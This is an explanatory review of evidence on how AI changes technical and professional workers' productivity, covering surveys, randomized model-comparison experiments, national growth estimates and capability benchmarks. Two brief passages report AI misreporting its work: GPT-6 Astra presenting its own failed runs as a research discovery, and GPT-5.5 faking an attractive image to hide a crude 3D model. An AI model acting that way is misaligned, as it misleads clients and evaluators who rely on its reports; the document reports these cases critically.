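Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper than running a trial and doesn't require anyone to work without AI. For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, without access to AI, their team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers put the value of respondents' work at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI. The median answer for speed was 3 times, and METR had expected it to be higher than the answers for value, for the reasons above.

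Respondents also estimated AI's effect on the value of their work at three dates. The medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. All three estimates come from one questionnaire in spring 2026, so the change between them reflects respondents' memories and forecasts, not repeated measurements. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecasts with what they later report.

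An experiment can help check only the figure for March 2025. The first trial was under way then, and its developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, which means working 1.25 times as fast. That is close to the 1.3 that the survey respondents remembered. METR considers the speed and value figures roughly comparable for that period, because people did not yet seem to be changing their tasks to suit AI. But the trial found that AI had increased the developers' time by 19%, which means they worked at about 0.84 times their usual speed and had misjudged the effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

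Subtracting 40 points from every later survey's estimate would be a mistake. According to METR, this is the only trial that has collected self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure, and it had 16 participants using early-2025 tools. The error in self-reports may have shrunk as people gained experience, or grown as agents made it harder to imagine doing a job by hand.

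The 2026 answers may also be too high for other reasons. Seven respondents gave a figure of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire about it. The survey is weak evidence of how much more productive AI makes technical workers, though it is good evidence that they feel much more productive with it.

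### Replacing the original design

METR's alternatives include better surveys and further tests of what AI agents can do alone. Four of the others are meant to measure effects on people at work, and each involves a trade-off.

| Design | Problem it eases | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the same fixed task | Developers can't withhold tasks | The task may be unlike their normal work |
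| Run short, intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people follow the rules | Long projects don't fit |
| Assign whole people to AI or no AI | Developers have less reason to pick which tasks to submit | More people refuse, and estimates are less precise |
| Use observational data | Nobody has to give up AI | Those who adopt AI may differ from those who don't |

Assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI makes the estimate much less precise. The late-2025 trial could compare tasks done by the same person, which removed most of the effect of differences in skill. If its 57 developers were instead split into two groups of about 28, a few unusually fast programmers in one group could hide a moderate effect of AI.

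Becker and colleagues let developers choose their own tasks in 2025 to avoid the weakness of fixed ones. An earlier experiment asked programmers to write a basic web server and found a speed-up of 56%, but most software work isn't like that, and AI models have probably seen many similar programs in training. Fixed tasks are much easier to repeat, though. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a set of about 50 tasks that engineers would redo with each new model, for around $10,000 each time. Experts would estimate how long each task takes without AI, so nobody would have to do the tasks without it. The measured time saving would then depend on those estimates. In the first METR trial, developers' forecasts of their time without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times, which is good enough to sort long tasks from short ones but leaves large errors on individual tasks.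 If the experts' estimates were all 30% too long, every new model would look better than it is by the same proportion.

Observational studies can be much larger. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents led engineers to add 30% more lines of code. But the firms did not complete significantly more software projects or smaller work items, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. They found a bottleneck in code review, which took longer and led to more revisions.

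This is a warning against measuring productivity by the amount of code. The first METR trial supports the same warning, since developers using AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast but still took longer to finish. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless used such counts to estimate productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Assuming that a line of code is still worth what it was before 2025, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and the evidence from Chen and Stratton's firms gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

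Better access to a company's records doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty. For example, much of the redacted evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Chen and Stratton's method could also lose its control group, since it needs firms that have not yet adopted the tools.

METR's newest trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), drops the AI-free condition. In this pilot, published on 30 November, participants all tried to make the same model-training script run faster, each using one of two Claude models assigned at random. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what eight hours produced with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, but this also means the pilot can't show how much either model adds to unaided work.

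## Can an experiment measure the effect of better models directly?

METR's pilot compared only two models, but a larger experiment can compare a dozen, ranging from weak to strong. Researchers randomly assign each participant one model and give everyone the same kinds of tasks for the same pay. They then fit a line through the results, and its slope shows how much faster or better people work as the model improves. An ordinary trial estimates only the effect of a single tool.

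A simple version of the line is

ln T = a + b × log₁₀ C,

where T is the time a task takes and C is the model's training compute, the number of calculations its developer used to train it. If b is −0.10, a model with ten times the training compute cuts task time by nearly 10%. Training compute is only a rough stand-in for capability, since a well-designed small model can beat a badly designed large one.

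Repeated trials like METR's can't easily separate the effect of better models from everything else that changes over time, but in this experiment people use all the models during the same period. The experimenter can also have everyone use the models through the same chat window. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that if one group had a better interface, it would be impossible to attribute any difference between the groups to the AI alone.

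### The translation experiment

The economist Ali Merali used the design in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024). In machine learning, "scaling laws" describe how a model's errors fall predictably as its training compute grows. Merali wanted to know whether the productivity of people using the model also rises predictably with training compute.

The participants were 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each first translated a text without help, to measure their skill. They then translated five more short texts, either with one of 13 language models or alone. Only about 22 people worked alone, because the slope comes from comparing models with each other. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of seven, and a grade of six or more earned a $2 bonus.

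With any model, the average time per text fell from about 10 minutes to 7. Among the people with a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute was associated with:

- 12.3% less time per text;
- a grade 0.25 points higher, or 0.18 standard deviations;
- 16.1% higher earnings per minute, including bonuses.

Translators who had been slow on the unaided text gained most. Their time fell by 21.1% for each tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the fast ones. Less skilled workers also benefited more in the call-centre study, but here the difference in benefit grew as the models got stronger.

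The 12.3% reduction comes from a regression on time in seconds. When Merali used the logarithm of time instead, the reduction was about 9%, which is the better figure to compare with the later experiment.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

Merali's second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), applied the design to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a control group. About 90% of applicants failed the screening. Each participant did one task from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or evaluating supplier contracts. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15, or $30 if an expert graded their work five or higher out of seven.

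The table shows the main slopes. The intervals are approximate and follow from the published standard errors. The grades are for analytical tasks only.

| Slope | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task time, per year of model progress | −8% | −15% to −0.5% |
| Task time, per tenfold training compute | −6% | −16% to +6% |
| Grade of the AI's own work, per tenfold compute | +0.51 points | +0.2 to +0.8 |
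| Grade of people using AI, per tenfold compute | −0.03 points | −0.3 to +0.3 |

The headline 8% figure doesn't isolate the effect of better models. To calculate it, Merali dated each model by the number of months between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the model's own release. The regression also included people without AI, about a third of the sample, with a date of zero months.

Suppose a task takes 25 minutes without AI and 22 minutes with a model released either one or two years after ChatGPT. The newer model is no better than the older one, but a straight line fitted to the three times, with no AI counted as year zero, falls by 1.5 minutes a year, or 6% of the unaided time. Some of Merali's 8% may likewise come from having AI at all rather than from better models.

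The compute slope leaves out the people without AI, so it is a cleaner measure of what a better model adds, but it is much less certain. Its p-value is about 0.31, which means a slope at least this far from zero would appear nearly a third of the time even if training compute made no difference. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats each of the 316 AI users as independent evidence. But there were only 13 models, and an oddity of one model, such as slow replies, affects everyone assigned to it.

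### Analysis and tool use

Merali separated analytical tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test, from "agentic" tasks that needed several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Access to any model raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but only $0.34 on agentic ones. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.043).

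The evidence that model progress speeds up analytical and agentic tasks at different rates is weaker. In the main analysis, a year of model progress cut task time by 10.7% on analytical tasks and 4.8% on agentic tasks, but the agentic figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. After Merali adjusted for participants' backgrounds, both figures were about 10%.

The models in this experiment could do little except give advice on the agentic tasks, because participants used a text-only chat window and had to carry out the steps in the spreadsheet or email program themselves. An agent that can operate those programs can carry out the steps itself, so the small gain on these tasks is weak evidence of how much the agents of 2026 help.

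### Why did quality stay flat?

Merali also had 11 of the models do the analytical tasks alone. Their grades rose with training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.5, while people with AI averaged about 4.35, whether their model was weak or strong.

Merali concludes that people improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. The two grade slopes differ by more than chance would readily produce, so something about working with a person limited quality. Bad editing could explain this, but participants also wrote their own prompts, and some may never have got the model to produce a draft worth six points. The pay scheme also gave them no reason to aim for more than a five.

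Better models may also fail to produce better results if workers overrate them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper, models a worker who divides limited effort among projects. More effort on a project makes it more likely to succeed, but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a stronger model always raises total output. If she overrates it, she may cut her effort so far that a stronger model lowers output over some range. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly.

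This fits a worker who sends unread drafts to customers. It doesn't explain how someone could turn a six-point draft into a four-point report, because extra human effort always helps in Qi and Wang's model. Flat quality also isn't a general rule, since the translators' grades rose with training compute. A translator can paste in a text and get back a nearly finished product, while a consultant has to explain a situation to the model first.

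### How much of the gain comes from compute?

A newer model may be better because its developer spent more on training or because the developer found better methods. Merali tried to separate the two:

1. The monthly slope of 0.0069 in log time, multiplied by 12, gives a total gain of 0.083 a year.
2. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by the compute slope, 0.0608, gives 0.048 a year.
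3. The remainder, 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035, is the contribution of better methods, which Merali calls algorithmic progress.

Compute's share is 0.048 ÷ 0.083, or 58%, which leaves 42% for algorithms. The paper gives this split in its discussion but gives 56% and 44% in its abstract and main analysis.

The two-point discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the compute slope. Even if the yearly total were exactly right, the interval for compute's share would run from about −50% to 170%. The two slopes also come from different groups, since only the yearly slope includes people without AI. And models with more compute tend to be newer, so the compute slope may already include some of the benefit of better methods. A government therefore can't use the experiment to determine whether slower growth in computing power would slow the gains at work.

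### From a slope to a national estimate

Merali uses the results to estimate how much AI will raise US productivity over ten years, with a formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu circulated in 2024. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. For example, suppose wages for certain tasks make up 10% of all costs in the economy and AI halves them. The economy saves 5% of its costs, so it can produce about 5% more with the same resources.

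The formula multiplies four numbers:

national gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × average saving per task × labour's share of costs.

The inputs that Merali takes from Acemoglu are 19.9% for the tasks AI can affect, 27% for the saving and 57% for labour's share. The share worth automating is 23%. Together they give

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007,

or 0.7% over a decade. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, a comparison of national estimates, gives Acemoglu's result as 0.62%, with slightly different inputs.

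The 27% is the average of a 14% gain in the call-centre study and a 40% gain in an experiment on professional writing with ChatGPT. A forecast for the 2030s therefore depended partly on results from a GPT-3 assistant. Replacing the 27% with a current estimate and a slope is sensible, but Merali's calculation makes other changes too.

It starts from the finding that access to AI raised base earnings per minute by 81.3%, so workers with AI count as 1.813 times as productive. It then assumes that task time falls by a further 8% a year and takes the fifth year as typical of the decade. After five years, tasks take 0.92⁵ = 0.66 of their current time. Dividing 1.813 by 0.66 gives 2.75, a productivity rise of about 175%. The national gain is then

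0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199,

or about 20%.

The 175% figure is a rise in productivity, but the formula takes a cost saving. The two are close for small gains (14% more output per hour means 12% less time per unit) but far apart for large ones. A worker who is 2.751 times as productive needs 1 ÷ 2.751 = 36% of the original time, a saving of 64%. Putting 64% into the formula gives 7%, not 20%.

The formula can't give a result of 20%. A saving can't exceed 100%, and even if AI did all the affected tasks at no cost, the formula would give only 0.199 × 1 × 0.57 = 11%.

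Adhikari points out that the formula is an approximation that understates large gains, because people may want more of a task when it becomes much cheaper. A version that uses the natural logarithm of the speed-up allows for this and gives about 11.5%. But it assumes that the task's share of spending in the economy stays the same. That is optimistic if other steps become bottlenecks, as when a lawyer drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for a court date.

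The calculation also drops the 23% share of tasks worth automating. Merali explained in the translation paper that the figure came from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to buy cameras, while the AI in the translation experiment cost less than a dollar in total for nearly 1,400 tasks. This is a good reason to think 23% is too low for chatbots, but not that the right figure is 100%. Firms also pay to connect AI to their records, train staff and check its work. In the experiments, participants got a working tool and a task that suited it.

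The table shows how much each choice matters. Every row also includes the 0.199 and the 0.57.

| Version | Share worth automating | Gain per task | National gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.7% |
| Merali's 2025 inputs | 1 | 1.751 | 19.9% |
| Logarithm of the speed-up | 1 | 1.012 | 11.5% |
| Cost saving | 1 | 0.636 | 7.2% |
| Cost saving, with the 23% restored | 0.23 | 0.636 | 1.7% |

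Even 7% may be too high, because the 81.3% starting point is doubtful. In Merali's tables, the control group took 1,600 seconds on average, and AI users took 101 seconds less. Adjusting for profession and task raised the difference to 143 seconds, about 9% of the control group's time, but it was still not statistically significant.

Earnings per minute can rise much more than average time falls, because a few very quick workers pull up the average. If two people each take 30 minutes to finish a $15 task, they both earn $0.50 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 55, the average time is still 30 minutes, so an employer who pays by the hour saves nothing, but average earnings rise to $1.64 a minute.

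The percentage also depends on the starting level. Merali divides the gain by $0.69 a minute, which seems to be the level for one reference task in the regression. Without adjustment, AI users earned $1.47 a minute, 50% more than the control group's $0.98.

If we start from a 9% time saving and keep yearly progress at 8%, the formula gives about 4.5%, before any allowance for tasks that aren't worth automating. That is still several times Acemoglu's figure. Most of it now comes from the assumed yearly progress, which is partly an effect of having AI at all.

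Merali lets the saving per task grow for a decade but holds the share of tasks that AI can affect at 19.9%, an estimate from 2023. Better models will presumably be able to help with more tasks, which would make the projected gain too low. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research.

Adhikari shows how sensitive such estimates are to the gain per task. Anthropic put AI's effect at 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failures and bottlenecks. It used a similar share of wages to Acemoglu's but found that Claude made tasks 9 to 12 times as fast. Those speed-ups rely on Claude's estimates of how long people would have taken, and they cover only tasks that users chose to give it. A randomized slope is better evidence than these speed-ups if researchers can measure it precisely.

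### What a short chat experiment leaves out

The tasks in Merali's 2025 experiment took between 20 minutes and an hour. A strong model may be most useful on a project that lasts for days, where a weak one strays from the goal. If so, an experiment with short tasks would understate the effect of better models.

The participants also had little time to get used to their model. Someone who normally uses a recent chatbot may write prompts that an older one can't follow, and would do worse with it than an experienced user did when it was new. That would make the slope too steep. People given a new model, on the other hand, may not know what it can do and may give it only the work they gave the old one.

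The experiment also didn't have firms reorganize their work. If a team redesigned its work so that the model wrote every report and people only checked the facts, the fixed ceiling on quality might disappear. The experiment measures the effect of a better model on an unchanged job, which is useful to a firm whose supplier has just updated its chatbot but less useful for predicting the next ten years.

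### Do the 2026 experiments agree?

Several later studies compare people using models of different strength. Because their tasks and settings differ so much, their estimates of how much a better model helps can't be combined into one, but the studies do show where it helps.

Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, randomly gave 112 people one of three versions of Meta's Llama model and had them answer nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. The versions had 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Accuracy rose significantly between the smallest and the middle model but not between the middle and the largest. The time people took did not differ significantly.

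Model size made more difference when the models answered alone, with passages from the manual. Working with people closed the gap between the two larger models, partly because people could rephrase a question or look in the manual themselves. But people also missed errors. For example, when asked how long it takes to turn a plane around, the assistant often described a full circle, and participants didn't notice that turning around takes only half of one.

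*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found a similar narrowing among 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two models. Alone, GPT-4o got 71% right and a small Llama model got 39%, a gap of 32 percentage points. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 points and the Llama model raised them by 16, a gap of about 8 points, and the intervals for the two estimates overlapped.

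A trial at Google found a clearer benefit in real work. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering (2026)* compared the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro with a version that Google had trained further on its own code. For seven working days in September 2025, Google randomly assigned 29,000 users to one or the other without telling them which. People with the customized model submitted 11% to 14% more code changes that used the AI agent, and needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation.

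The customized model was only about 5% better on tests of software engineering and was worse on some tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A model's fit to the job can therefore matter more than its general strength. The outcome also somewhat overstates the customized model's benefit, because it counts only changes made with the agent. Some developers may have given the agent work they would otherwise have done by hand, without finishing more work overall. Some users in the control group noticed that their model was worse and looked for ways around the experiment.

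*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied the effect of a US export control directive that cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a coding test. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had stayed on Opus 4.8. The share of pull requests merged into projects within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

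That measure had little room to improve. Developers who later used Fable 5 were already merging about 93% of their pull requests within a week before its release, and in a sample of the study's pull requests, 95% had been merged by the developer who wrote them. Hua therefore also counted merged pull requests per week around six ordinary upgrades. Developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

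Hua's result doesn't contradict Merali's slope, although Hua presents the findings as different. Successive Claude models came out two or three months apart, so at 8% a year, each upgrade would save only 1% or 2% of task time, far too little for Hua's study to detect. The result is evidence against a large jump in finished work with each release.

| Study | Who decided which model people used | Stronger model compared with weaker |
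|---|---|---|
| Merali, translation | Chance | 12% less time per tenfold compute, better quality |
| Merali, business tasks | Chance | About 6% less time per tenfold compute (uncertain), same quality |
| Froma and colleagues | Chance | More accurate up to the middle size, then no clear gain |
| Google | Chance | 11–14% more code changes using the agent |
| METR's pilot | Chance | 1.8 times as fast |
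| Hua | Government directive, then users' own upgrades | No clear change in merged work |

METR's result stands out, possibly because its task, making a program run faster, always left room for improvement, and participants could measure every gain. By contrast, Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI work that the older model could already do. Similarly, a middle-sized model was enough for most questions about the flight manual. If this explanation is right, the slope depends on how hard the task is for the weaker model, and a single national slope would be misleading. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

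A more precise version of Merali's experiment would not be expensive. It would need about 2,400 people using AI, instead of 316, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% cut in time per tenfold increase in compute, if the models covered the same range of compute. Even if everyone earned the full $30, their pay would total about $72,000. Researchers would also need more than 13 models, because adding participants doesn't average out the quirks of individual models.

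## On what scale should capability be measured?

Merali measured the benefit of better models per year of progress and per tenfold increase in training compute. Both units are convenient, but they measure capability only indirectly. To tie a finding to a capability level, researchers need a scale that covers both the model in the study and later models. Besides date and compute, they can use a combined index of test scores, the length of the tasks a model can finish, experts' grades on samples of its work, or the share of paid projects it can complete.

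### Release date and training compute

Release dates are easy to look up, but companies release weak and strong models in the same month. A year isn't a constant unit of capability either. If progress has sped up, as METR estimates, a year of releases now brings a larger gain than it did in 2024.

Training compute at least describes the model itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate which implies that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, explained below. However, developers also find better methods, and one estimate the paper cites is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 2026 model would perform like a 2024 model trained with nine times as much compute, and score about 14 points higher than a 2024 model trained with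 the same amount. Other estimates of this progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so nobody can precisely adjust compute for better methods. Data on the compute used to train models released since 2024 are also scarce.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, because 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Testing specialists handle it with item response theory, which estimates the pupils' ability and the exams' difficulty together. Epoch AI applies this method to AI models and 41 benchmarks.

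The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
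|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch estimates all three quantities from the scores alone. Suppose models A and B have taken one test, and B and C have taken another. B's two scores show which test is harder, which makes A and C comparable. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This rule may exclude early models, many of which never took the newer tests or scored close to zero on them.

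*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at about 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 169 in November 2026, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. These scores can change even when the models don't. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Jaeho Lee) gives the older Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. Both figures come from Epoch, which periodically adds results and refits the index. Index scores therefore have vintages, as estimates of national output do, and a study that quotes a score should give its date.

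The index has no true zero, so a model scoring 174 is not 16% more capable than one scoring 150. Even treating ten points as the same improvement everywhere on the scale requires assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents this as the simplest workable framework. The index ranks models fairly reliably, but the sizes of the gaps between them are less certain.

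### METR's time horizon

METR's scale has a more familiar unit, the hour. It measures the length of task that a model can finish, where length means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the AI takes. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and related technical work, finds out how long they take people, and has each model attempt them. It then fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

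Here t is the time a person needs, and h and β are the numbers that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.7, the curve gives:

| Time a person needs | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model succeeds | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

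An employer who needs the work to be right four times out of five should therefore think of this as a one-hour model.

METR's formula has the same shape as Epoch's, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to do it, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models perform on it. METR's approach works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. That holds fairly well in software, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it fails on a wider range of freelance work, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

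The choice between hours and doublings also affects how fast progress appears. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a chart in hours, the curve steepens sharply because going from 4 to 8 hours adds as much as all earlier progress combined. The same data form a nearly straight line on a chart in doublings, and neither chart shows how much more the work is worth.

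### Samples of professional work

Three newer benchmarks use tasks that resemble paid work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared them in February:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from banking, consulting and law | 240 freelance projects |
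| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who judges the result | Human experts | An AI with a checklist | Human experts |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

For GDPval, OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US output and picked occupations in which much of the work is digital. Experts in each occupation wrote 30 tasks for it. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list. Human experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

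GPT-5.2 Pro scored the 74%, with judges preferring its work 60% of the time and considering it equal another 14%. A high score doesn't mean AI could do most of these people's jobs, because the instructions contain everything the model needs apart from what it can find on the web, nobody changes their mind halfway through, and there are no company policies to follow. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

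APEX-Agents makes its tasks somewhat messier by giving the model folders full of irrelevant files. By late 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed a top score of 75.5%, for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Mercor had by then released version 1.1 of the test, so the rise from 30% may not come entirely from better models.

An employer can also build a test from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, using the standards Epoch applies to people. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and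 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and still none met the standard.

### Completion of paid projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a market test, because its projects are jobs that clients paid for on the freelance platform Upwork. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page puts their total value at more than $140,000, or roughly $600 each. A few large projects raise that average, and Scale AI gives medians of $200 and 11.5 hours per project. Each AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

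| Period | Best system | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Best agent at release | 2.5% (6 of 240) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% (10) |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% (38) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% (99) |

The November figure comes from comparisons that Anthropic published. Hinchcliffe reports it alongside scores of 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With only 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 41.3% by about six percentage points either way, but the gap between Fable 5.2 and the other two models is much larger.

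The projects differ from remote work as a whole, so the 41% figure does not show how much remote work AI can do. Evaluators must be able to judge each result by looking or listening, so the projects lean heavily towards design, video and audio. They are also self-contained, while many remote jobs consist largely of dealing with colleagues and customers.

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on earlier models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, but people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a room whose 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it can help track relative progress,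 but it can't show how much work a client would accept.

### Uneven ability

A combined score hides differences between tasks. Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index and had a record score of 170 on the mathematics version, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A software firm that chose by the overall ranking would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

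One solution is a separate index for each type of work. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for fields such as law and finance. Each index weights abilities by how often they appear in the field's real tasks. Exposure scores for occupations use similar weights.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, first published in June 2025, rate AI on nine separate scales instead of giving a single total. The scales include language, problem solving, social interaction and handling physical objects, and each has five levels, from simple abilities to full human equivalence. In the first edition, which described AI as of late 2024, every rating was level 2 or 3. The indicators cover abilities that few office benchmarks test, and they describe each level in words that a non-specialist can compare with the demands of a job. But five levels are too coarse to separate one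 model from its successor, and a panel of experts can't revise the ratings every three months.

Researchers disagree about how much unevenness matters. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a model that often works at an expert's level but is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found broader progress. In more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks, AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once instead of jumping ahead on a few. This supports using a single index, but the study included only text tasks that a language model could attempt. Both accounts can be right, since a model may improve at every task and still be much worse at some than others.

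### Tools, reliability and saturation

A score depends on the tools and time a model is given, as well as on the model itself. In the first Remote Labor Index tests, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised drafts until the first one fixed them. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may therefore come from these changes. They can't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even with a longer time limit and added software.

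Small differences in reliability can have large effects. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must be right, and the AI's mistakes are independent. At 95% reliability per step, it gets the whole job right about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points, but the employer might go from checking everything to checking a sample. A large improvement can also have little effect if the model remains too unreliable to use. Hong and colleagues removed one basic task from their test, and therefore from the 65% average, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

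Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models all score close to 100%. Under Epoch's formula, a model at 169 should score 99.3% on the ARC-AGI test in the earlier table, and a model at 174 should score 99.8%. A five-point difference in capability changes the score by only half a percentage point, which noise or a few faulty questions could easily hide. Adding harder tests lets a combined index keep measuring progress among the best models, but the measured progress then depends heavily on which tests people have recently chosen to build.

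### Price

Two models with the same score can have very different economic effects if one costs a hundred times as much. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The drop was much faster in one of its examples, where the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

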